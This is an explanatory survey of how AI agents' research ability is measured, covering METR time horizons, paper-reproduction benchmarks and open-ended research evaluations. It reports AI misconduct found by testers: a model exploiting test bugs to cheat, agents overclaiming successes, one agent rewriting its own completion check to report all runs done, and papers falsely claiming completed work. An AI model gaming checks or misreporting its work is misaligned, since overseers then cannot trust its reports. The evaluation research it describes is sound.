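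Developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade, so Kwa thinks it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. Most of those tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which developers were already targeting, so a developer could raise its model's horizon considerably without trying to do well on METR's test.

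### When the agent cheats

METR's *GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a test that produced three very different horizons for one model, Sol. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a 16-hour task. It solves the task honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. The table gives the agent's success rate under each way of counting, the horizon this task alone would imply with β at 0.7, and METR's results for Sol.

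| Runs with cheating count as | Invented success rate | Implied horizon | Sol's horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 3 of 10 | 7 h | 11.3 h (5–40 h) |
| Nothing (discarded) | 3 of 6 | 16 h | 71 h (13–11,400 h) |
| Successes | 7 of 10 | 37 h | More than 270 h |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for someone who wants to use the agent's work, because a forged solution is worthless. But an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this scoring may seriously underestimate the most a model could do. The result also depends on how well METR detects cheating, since any cheating the reviewers miss counts as a success.

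If cheating counts as success, the agent is credited with the full time a human would need, even though it never produced a solution. A 20-hour task might have a bug that takes ten minutes to exploit. The time horizon then partly measures how well the testers secured their software.

Discarding the runs assumes that the agent cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't solve. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes would-be failures and inflates the horizon. For Sol, it also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

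The methods measure different things, so more data wouldn't settle which is right. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable guess, but reasoning from the trend can't show whether Sol departed from it.

### From software tasks to research

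METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the results. Like the scored tests in the previous section, they leave out the choice of what to study. Decent evidence also suggests that agents do worse as tasks become less tidy. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues found this within their own set of tasks, and performance dropped substantially in later METR work that graded agents' output as a whole instead of with automatic tests. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, which found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Many research results have no equivalent of a test suite, so such errors would be harder to notice in research. In its system card for GPT-5.6, which R&D World quotes, OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating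 research results".

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes professionals who are new to it, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A researcher who already knew the code might need only 20 minutes. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may therefore replace much less than 16 hours of an experienced researcher's work.

The horizon also varies by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Growth rates were broadly similar across fields, which suggests that a trend in software is better evidence of the direction of other fields than of their current level. Even within software, a task's length doesn't always predict its difficulty. OpenAI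 found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success on them, and Kwa doesn't know why.

Very long horizons are hard to interpret as well as to measure. Most projects that take a person months involve working with others, and METR has no tasks in which the agent works with a human over several rounds. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with none, and says the current tasks can't be used to tell which.

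### Money instead of hours

METR's proposals for new metrics mostly replace the single pass mark with curves of performance against spending. Tom Cunningham, who surveyed the proposals for METR, suggests one modest change, a continuous time horizon. An agent that reaches the score people typically reach after 11 hours gets credit for 11 hours, whereas under a pass mark set at 8 hours, it would only count as passing. This uses the data far more efficiently, but it requires measuring how people's scores rise with time.

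The expenditure horizon, a bigger departure, is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. If an agent improves a program more than a person does at $500, but the person does better above $5,000, the horizon is somewhere between those amounts. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the first results, from a contest to train a small language model quickly, underwhelming. The horizon can't be measured once agents do better at every budget, because there is no longer a point at which people overtake them.

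Cunningham notes that a ratio of costs would still work then. If a person needs $6,000 to reach a given score and the agent needs $500, the ratio is 12, and it can keep rising no matter how good agents become. All these metrics still need a score that the agent can't fake, so they help with saturation much more than with cheating or with research that nobody can score automatically. METR has also begun to study AI's effects on work directly, and in October 2026 it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

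## Can agents reproduce published research?

Agents can now rerun the code behind a published paper almost every time, at least when the code is known to work. They do much worse when they have to rebuild a study from the paper's text. The scored tests described earlier let an agent use any method that improved its score, whereas reproducing a study means following someone else's method and getting the same result.

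People use "reproduction" and "replication" for three tasks, which test different skills.

| Task | The agent starts with | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | The paper, its code and its data | Installing software, fixing errors, finding the right number in the output |
| Rebuilding the study | The paper, and sometimes its data | Filling gaps in a description, writing and running experiments, checking them against the paper |
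| Replicating with new data | The paper and one of its claims | Finding suitable data, planning an analysis, judging whether the claim holds |

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) defines replication as requiring new data. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) uses the word, as machine-learning researchers often do, to mean rewriting an experiment's code.

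### Rerunning the code

CORE-Bench, a test from 2024, gives an agent a paper's code and data and asks questions that it should only be able to answer by running the code. In 20 of the 45 tasks at the hardest level, an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer in a results file left in place. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found these shortcuts by going through agents' logs, along with 15 errors in the tasks. On their corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex but 51% in another scaffold.

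CORE-Bench takes its tasks from a website that hosts runnable code, so it favours projects that were already reproducible, as *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out. Agents would probably score lower on a random sample of papers.

In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people who worked with an agent reproduced papers about twice as fast as people who worked alone. A fifth of the unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit, so the real speed-up was probably larger.

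### PaperBench and its tree of requirements

To test agents on something between rerunning a paper's code and rebuilding it, Kim and colleagues deleted functions from the working code of four machine-learning papers. The best agents passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing, 9.6% with two, and almost none with five. Each agent had at most 30 minutes and a dollar's worth of model use, and the models are now old, so the steep decline is more informative than the exact percentages.

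*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent has to write all the code itself, without looking at the original. The testers then run its code on a fresh machine, so that the agent can't simply type in the expected numbers.

An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which has the form of a tree. The root is the whole replication, the branches are the paper's main results, and the leaves are requirements small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. A language model marks each leaf as a pass (1) or a fail (0), and every node above the leaves gets the weighted average of its children:

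node's score = sum of (weight × child's score) / sum of weights

Suppose the data-filter study from the earlier example had such a rubric, and one node had three children. "The filter works as described" has weight 2 and scores 1. "The gain in accuracy matches the paper" has weight 1 and scores 0. "Both training runs finished" has weight 1 and scores 0.5, because it has two equally weighted leaves, one for each run, and only one run finished. The node's score is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.625, so the agent gets more than half the credit for this node without having reproduced the finding.

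Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in PaperBench's main test, averaged 21.0%, though the scores are not shares of papers replicated. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts per paper. The model was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. Most models stopped early, with messages that they had finished or couldn't continue. When Starace and colleagues graded only the code and ignored whether it ran, o1 scored 43.4%, against 24.4% on the full test with the same scaffold.

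*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest results for current models. It is a separate test from PaperBench, despite the similar name, and has 93 tasks in 12 research areas, from antenna design to computational biology. Most of the tasks depend on specialised simulation software. GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the rubric credit on average, but it passed the 90% mark that counts as full reproduction on only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents passed that mark. Astra got about 70% of the credit for setting up and running the simulations and 53% for validation, which means showing that the output supports the paper's claim. On one task, about a device that couples light into a chip, it got full marks for running the simulation but 42% for validation.

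### One number per paper

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a narrower task, which is to reproduce one number from a paper to within a set tolerance. It uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The number comes from the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the paper's main claim. For a method of adapting a vision-language model, it is an accuracy of 79.42% on one image collection. Each agent gets computing time suited to the experiment, up to 96 hours on a powerful GPU.

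Success depended heavily on what the authors had released. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers when code, data and trained weights were available. The best rate was 27% without the weights, when the agent had to train the model first, and 15% without code. In a 2019 study of different papers, the researcher Raff reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without the authors' code.

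RECLAIM excluded Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so stronger agents would probably do better than the ones it tested, though how much better is uncertain. The strongest agent it tested was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On PaperBenchX, a later version of that model fully reproduced 7 tasks, and Astra fully reproduced 13.

Each of the four agents tried to reproduce each paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. In another 76, the agent ran the right experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance. Nobody reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so the mismatches could be due to the agent, the hardware, chance or the paper. The most common clear mistake, made in 63 attempts, was rewriting the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 attempts the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong model or file from those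 the authors had released.

Agents rarely ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of the time allowed on average. On the papers that needed the most computing time, agents used 6% of their allowance and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they checked it against a number in the paper before using much computing time on it.

The agents did not report their own successes accurately. They claimed 128, but the grader counted 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and had 27.

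A failed attempt to reproduce a paper is also only weak evidence that the paper is wrong. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) describes an event at which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 conference papers. They fully reproduced 266 papers, and independent teams got conflicting results on 242.

### Materials science

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 85 claims from ten papers in this field, where researchers simulate how materials behave. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, reproduced 53% of the claims.

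When the agents had the authors' custom code, models or data, success rates ranged from 37% to 71%. When they had to recover the procedure mainly from the paper, every agent except Opus had a success rate close to zero. For some claims, the agents were given the simulation results and only had to analyse them, but success rates were still only 36% to 45%. Interpreting results seems to be a separate weakness from running simulations. In one case the agent matched the published number almost exactly but had calculated it on a different subset of the data, so the match was not evidence for the claim.

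On PaperBenchX, by contrast, computational materials science was the easiest of the 12 areas, with agents earning 84% of the credit on average. That test used mostly newer models and supplied installed software and a specification of what to simulate and which outputs to produce. So much of the difficulty that Huang and colleagues found may lie in working out steps that papers leave unstated. Rebuilding can also be easier in other fields. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the original data and descriptions of the methods from 48 social-science papers, and the agents largely recovered the published results.

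### Testing a claim on new data

Most reproduction tests use only findings that hold up, so they can't show whether an agent would notice one that doesn't. ReplicatorBench includes both kinds. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit, built it with three universities and funding from Coefficient Giving. The benchmark has 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. Of these, 20 met the teams' criteria for a successful replication and 19 did not.

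The agent works in three stages. First, it extracts the details of the claim from the paper and searches the web for new data. It then preregisters a plan, committing to an analysis and a criterion for success before seeing the results, and runs the analysis. Finally, it decides whether the result meets the criterion, normally a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) presents these stages as the main difference from earlier tests, most of which grade only the final answer.

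GPT-5, the best of the four models, reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the 39 claims (77%). An agent that always answered "replicated" would have got 20 right, and GPT-5-mini got 19. With so few claims, GPT-5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. All four models are well behind today's best models.

The 77% does not account for finding the data, which was the hardest step. For the 19 claims with new data online, GPT-5 found at least one of the required sources for 12 and all of them for only 3. Nguyen and colleagues gave the agents the correct data for the later stages regardless of what they had found. GPT-5 also had the analysis code, and it agreed with the human teams less often without it. About half of the original studies were experiments, and a real replication of those would involve recruiting people and collecting data.

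Some errors were not visible in the final run. One agent's program crashed because it had not loaded any data. The agent fixed the crash by loading a file with almost the right name. The program then ran without crashing but led to the wrong conclusion.

### When a model does the grading

Grading one PaperBench attempt takes an expert tens of hours, while a model does it for about $66. CORE-Bench can simply check numbers, but PaperBench, PaperBenchX, RECLAIM, ReplicatorBench and the materials-science test all use model judges for at least part of the grading. Testers compare the judge's verdicts with people's, often using a measure called F1:

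F1 = 2 × successes both agree on / (judge's successes + people's successes)

RECLAIM's judge had an F1 score of 0.82 and PaperBench's had 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement with people. If people had also counted 73 successes in RECLAIM, they and the judge would have agreed on about 60 of them, and each would have counted about 13 that the other rejected. The overall success rate would be right even though people and the judge disagreed on about 26 verdicts.

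Rubric scores can depend much more on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues had two models grade the interpretation stage of the same runs on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Agent's model | Score from GPT-4o | Score from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.3 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 53.4 |

The choice of judge changes both the scores and which model ranks first. GPT-4o agreed more closely with human graders, but those graders agreed only moderately with one another, so there is no firm standard for correcting the judges. The 77% figure avoids this problem because it compares a yes-or-no verdict with the human team's.

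A judge's errors matter more when developers train a model on the judge's scores. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a small model trained to recreate figures from papers by directing a coding agent. A model judge provided both the training signal and the final scores. By those scores, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from a type of paper absent from its training. Experts agreed with the judge when they saw attempts it had scored in Faraday's favour. This is some evidence that Faraday had not just learned to get high scores from the judge, but it doesn't confirm how often Faraday wins.

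### Working from someone else's design

Contamination is hard to rule out because the papers, and often their code, are public before the test. Salunkhe and colleagues note that every model they tested was released after the papers were published, so memorized code may have raised success rates on papers whose code was public.

Even without contamination, an agent that rebuilds a study follows somebody else's design. As in the scored tests, it doesn't choose the question. In a reproduction, the original researchers have also chosen the method and the comparisons, usually leaving out the ideas that failed, and they have published the answer. An agent that rebuilds the data-filter study can keep looking for bugs until its gain in accuracy matches the paper's. The researchers who first tested the filter had no published figure to compare with, so they might have missed a bug that halved the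 gain.

Falck and colleagues argue that replication requires much of the exploration found in open-ended research, because papers omit many details. That seems right for decisions within an experiment, such as how to shrink it to fit a budget, but the agent never has to decide which experiment is worth doing.

An agent that fails to reproduce papers may still be able to do original work, since in its own project it could choose methods and software that it handles well. *NatureBench* (2026) lets agents tackle a published paper's problem in any way they like, with the target of matching or beating the paper's best result. An agent that beats that result has solved the problem, but it may not have tested whether the paper's method works.

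## Can agents carry an open-ended project from question to paper?

Agents can take a research question and return a finished manuscript with very little human help. In the two main tests of 2026, none of the manuscripts agents produced met the standards of the scientists who had posed the questions. In an open-ended project, the agent must decide which experiments would answer the question, when to abandon an idea and when the evidence is good enough, all of which scored tests and reproductions leave to people. The testers also have no known answer to compare the agent's result with.

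### Shadow evaluations

People who have just answered a research question are well placed to grade an agent's attempt at it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the original authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. Using unpublished papers avoids contamination. Blind peer review is less informative, because its verdicts depend heavily on chance and a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

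The first two evaluations, part of a project called CRUX, took their research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas question, from David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues, is whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The TabPFN question, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, concerns a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task is to design an alarm that goes off when new data make those predictions materially less accurate.

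Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credits and full web access. It could also get reviews of its drafts from a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

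The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Nguyen objected most to the TabPFN paper's main conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", but also wrote that, in Nguyen's experience, those particular signals don't work. So the experimental results may well be right, and the error was in what the agent inferred from them. Africa found it significant that, in the Personas paper, a model that had picked up the style of a misaligned model did not take misaligned actions.

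Twelve of the project's collaborators made forecasts before seeing any results, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that the authors would rate a paper at least a weak accept. They were too pessimistic about engineering. Most expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did.

### Why the projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' logs.

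| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what a publishable result requires | The Personas agent based its study on five hand-picked traits, and the results did not extend to ten |
| Uncreative responses to problems | The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject", without changing its basic approach |
| No fresh start after a dead end | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and tried no new one in the more than 100 hours that remained |
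| Poor awareness of time and money | One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had recommended rejection |
| Drift from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit |

The agents' early ideas were good. Both reviewers said the hypotheses resembled their own first approaches to the problem. But each agent started with its most ambitious idea, tested it quickly on small or artificial data, and dropped it when the test failed. After several rounds, it was left with its least interesting idea. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It saw some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours.

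A researcher can easily reject a good idea after a quick test. Suppose the data filter from the earlier example raises accuracy by one point, and chance shifts the accuracy of each training run by about two points (one standard deviation). A single run with the filter would then score lower than a single run without it 36% of the time. A careful researcher would repeat the comparison before giving up, and the agents had enough budget to do so, since one used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%.

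The agents also got good advice from the AI reviews, which covered many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, including the hand-picked traits. But the reviews listed these among many minor points, and the agents treated every point as equally important, usually responding by adding caveats or narrowing a claim. The subagent never recommended acceptance, which may mean that models are better at judging research than at doing it. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

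### How much can two papers show?

Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, as the collaborators guessed, two attempts would both fail about half the time. The low scores and the similar mistakes in both runs are more informative than the number of rejections. Both papers were empirical machine-learning research, so the result may not apply to more incremental questions or to other fields.

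The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. In a side comment that Africa would have left out of a formal review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Both reviewers are also coauthors of the evaluation, and one member of its five-person core team is a coauthor of the TabPFN paper. In reply, Kirgis and colleagues say that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the agents' work. The AI reviewers had no competing paper to defend, and the subagent's usual verdict was a weak reject. Human bias might therefore explain some of the gap between a weak reject and a strong one, but it probably didn't turn a good paper into a bad one. (One outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts.)

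The scaffold may have held the agents back. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of what it had accumulated each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol's experiments were again too small, and its paper made no new contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite direction, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had little left to scale up the one it chose. Sol did find and use a real dataset whose contents had shifted, while Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The original authors' published scores cover only the Opus papers.

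A single repeat can't rule out that a better scaffold would help. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, that runs several agents in parallel. It can also clear their accumulated notes at intervals so that old ideas don't bias new ones, which addresses the backtracking problem. They argue that both the model and this kind of coordination matter. But they write that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius". Their own agents work towards a numerical score that the system or a person sets up at the start.

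Another objection concerns the evaluators' views. Some of the core team have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent, and they chose the papers, built the scaffold and interpreted the logs. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them, and those collaborators still dispute whether the agents lacked creativity or merely failed to revise their early beliefs. In the accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like adversarial collaborators on the core team in future.

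People who build research agents can be biased the other way. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the people who ran large groups of agents judged the agents' drafts "not obviously worse than an average paper" in the same fields. That is compatible with the CRUX result, since acceptance at a top conference requires a much better paper than the average one.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. A separate benchmark has since tested all three on open questions in the physical and computational sciences.

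### Fifteen directions from working scientists

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Nearly all the scientists were current or former staff of US national laboratories. As far as they knew, none of the 15 follow-ups had a published answer. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a physically principled replacement for a rule of thumb in a model of the forces between atoms. About half have no single number to improve, so the agent has to decide what experiment would answer the question.

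Each scientist also listed what a successful follow-up must contain. Claude Opus 5 turned these lists into detailed requirements, and the scientists made 112 edits to its drafts. The agent gets the original paper, its code and data, the direction and all the requirements. It can use the internet and has no time limit. If it stops early, the testers restart it for up to five rounds of checking and improvement.

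The requirements fall under three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the reader can trust the work. For example, every number in the paper traces to a log, and the code does what the paper describes.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records are all there, including items such as a timestamped plan from before the evaluation.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's own standard for success.

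For each condition, the score is a simple share:

share met = requirements met / requirements in the condition

A paper counts as valid only if the share is 1 for each of the three conditions. Lee and colleagues also report a looser grading that accepts 0.9. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, and a requirement counted as met only if the model judged it met at least three times.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none was valid. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, only one was complete, and none fully met the scientist's standard. Partial scores differ much more between models. In the table, "scientific and completeness requirements" combines the second and third conditions.

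| Agent's model | Integrity requirements met | Scientific and completeness requirements met | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Papers at least 90% sufficient (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
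| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 | 0 |

The all-or-nothing rule is harsh because projects have about 79 requirements on average. An agent that met each one 99% of the time, independently, would produce a valid paper on fewer than half of its attempts. A paper with sound science can fail because of a missing record, and 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. Nobody had pursued these directions before, so there is no human score to show how often a good researcher would pass.

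Still, the agents knew every requirement in advance, and 83 submissions missed the scientific targets themselves. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of REE's 100 scored problems but was at least 90% sufficient on only three of these 15 projects. Opus 4.8, the model used for both rejected papers in CRUX, had far lower partial scores here than Opus 5.5 or Astra, so the CRUX result may already be out of date.

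Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found some of the same behaviour that CRUX had. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported this as a limitation or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 58, it accepted weak checks of its own work. Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check the completed runs against that schedule instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

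Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours and DeepSeek in 19.5, but taking more time didn't seem to help. When Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent, longer ones scored no better.

### Unsupported claims

Most papers that failed the integrity check had several faults. Ninety did not match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that work had been completed. Only two presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

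Wrong numbers usually appeared in the agent's own files but belonged to a different result. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source there. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed. One agent reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

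This looks more like careless bookkeeping than invention, although that doesn't excuse the false claims of completed work. It also makes the errors harder to catch, because a program that only checks whether a number appears in the agent's files would accept 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. About 92% of the numbers it certified were traceable, but it failed to certify many good numbers, so a number it doesn't certify may still be correct.

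The total of 114 depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed 6. Astra came first while judging its own papers, which is a worry, but Opus 5.5 also rated the OpenAI agents' papers as the cleanest. The stricter program, which uses no language model, certified 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers, 63% in Sol's and between 8% and 17% in those of the other agents. Astra's lead on integrity is therefore probably real. Opus 5.5 did well with the official judge, but the program certified only 14% of the numbers in its papers, perhaps because the judge checks only a few headline results in each paper.

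CRUX found no significant misrepresentation in Opus 4.8's final papers, yet the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 projects in *Into the Unknown*. CRUX told its main agent to double-check the work of subagents, and the main agent caught five false or misreported results before the final draft. CRUX was also looking for deception, while *Into the Unknown* fails a paper for any mismatch. Nguyen noticed a mismatch in CRUX's TabPFN paper, whose main text and appendix described different tests behind the alarm, so that paper might have failed under the stricter rule.

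*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of complete physics projects, is similarly strict. High marks elsewhere can't make up for an incorrect result or a failed essential requirement, and the judge reads the code and logs as well as the paper.

### Taking the instructions away

Agents might fail at open-ended projects because they lack human direction or because the projects are hard. A test with one version of each task can't separate these explanations. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes four versions of each of its 60 projects, which span 11 fields. The versions of a project have the same goal, data, required outputs and scoring, and differ only in the information in their instructions.

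| Version | What the agent receives | Mean score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The complete procedure | 50.91 |
| B2 | The method, without the steps | 29.10 |
| B3 | The goal and data only | 26.62 |
| B4 | The same as B3, plus irrelevant information | 26.99 |

One project is to predict how a two-dimensional physical system changes over time. In B1, the agent gets the equation and the steps for solving it numerically. In B2, it is told only the type of equation and which numerical approaches are suitable. In B3, it gets the observations and must work out the rest.

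Messy data or a strict scorer would lower the scores on every version of a project, so the drop of 24.29 points from B1 to B3 isolates how much the agents depend on human guidance about method. About 90% of the drop comes from losing the step-by-step procedure. Losing the name of the method as well lowers the score by only another 2.48 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, not choosing the method.

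That seems a fair reading of the averages, but the small second drop may have other causes. The right method might be fairly obvious from the goal and data, which would be less true of a new question. The large first drop may also overstate the weakness. B1 specifies choices such as parameter values, so an agent that makes different but reasonable choices could end up further from the reference result. The agents also had no external tools, so they may have been unable to look up a procedure that a researcher would find in a paper.

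Some models depend on guidance more than others. With the full procedure, Claude Opus 5 scored 72.29 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 71.78. Without any guidance on method, Opus 5 scored 40.70 and Sol 51.60, a difference that a benchmark with full instructions would not have shown. Opus 5 ran only once, but the 11-point gap is large compared with the variation between Sol's runs.

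Missing guidance explains only part of the failure, since the average agent lost nearly half the available points even with the complete procedure. In B3, people still supplied the goal, the data and the list of outputs, so the test doesn't cover whether agents can choose a question.

### From question to paper, phase by phase

Epoch AI's six phases of research show where the agents in CRUX and *Into the Unknown* succeeded and failed. "Follow-ups" refers to the 135 papers from *Into the Unknown*.

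| Phase | What agents completed | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Proposed hypotheses much like the experts' own | Dropped their most ambitious ones within ten hours |
| Design | Planned experiments and many robustness checks | Used small or artificial datasets; 120 follow-ups missed a requirement on method |
| Build | Wrote the code and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing | The code didn't match the paper in 90 follow-ups |
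| Run | Ran hundreds of experiments without help | Left out planned runs and left budgets unspent |
| Analyse | Caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse a finding | Drew conclusions that were too broad; 104 follow-ups had inadequate analysis or explanation |
| Communicate | Produced complete, typeset manuscripts | Wrote dense prose and cited less than half as much as the authors' papers, on average |

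People chose the research questions in both studies, so the table covers only decisions within a project. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that choose their own questions and then receive criticism from another AI. The critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the agents adopted most of them. In every run, the criticism changed how the agents measured or compared things, but never which question they pursued. The CRUX agents also revised details more readily than direction, though their original choices may have been good enough.

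A weak paper can result from a bad choice of experiment or from bad execution. *rTaste* (2026) separates the two by having one agent register a follow-up experiment and a different model carry it out. An auditor then lists every departure from the registered plan and rates the experiment's research value. A null result doesn't count as a defect in execution.

Agents may be worse at analysis than their correct answers suggest, because they can sometimes answer from memory. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude agents answered 95% of questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. When the testers withdrew or reversed the evidence, the agents often noticed but kept their original answer. They scored 41% on a measure of whether their answers followed the evidence. An open question has no correct answer to remember, so an agent that sticks with its first expectation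 is much more likely to be wrong.

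## How much of recent mathematical research did AI do by itself?

In several major results of late 2026, AI found the main argument largely by itself. People had posed the problems, often decades earlier, and people usually helped check the proofs or make them readable. It's much harder to say what share of all mathematical research this amounts to, partly because companies tend to publish the problems their models solved and say little about the ones they failed to solve.

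### Why mathematics is the clearest case

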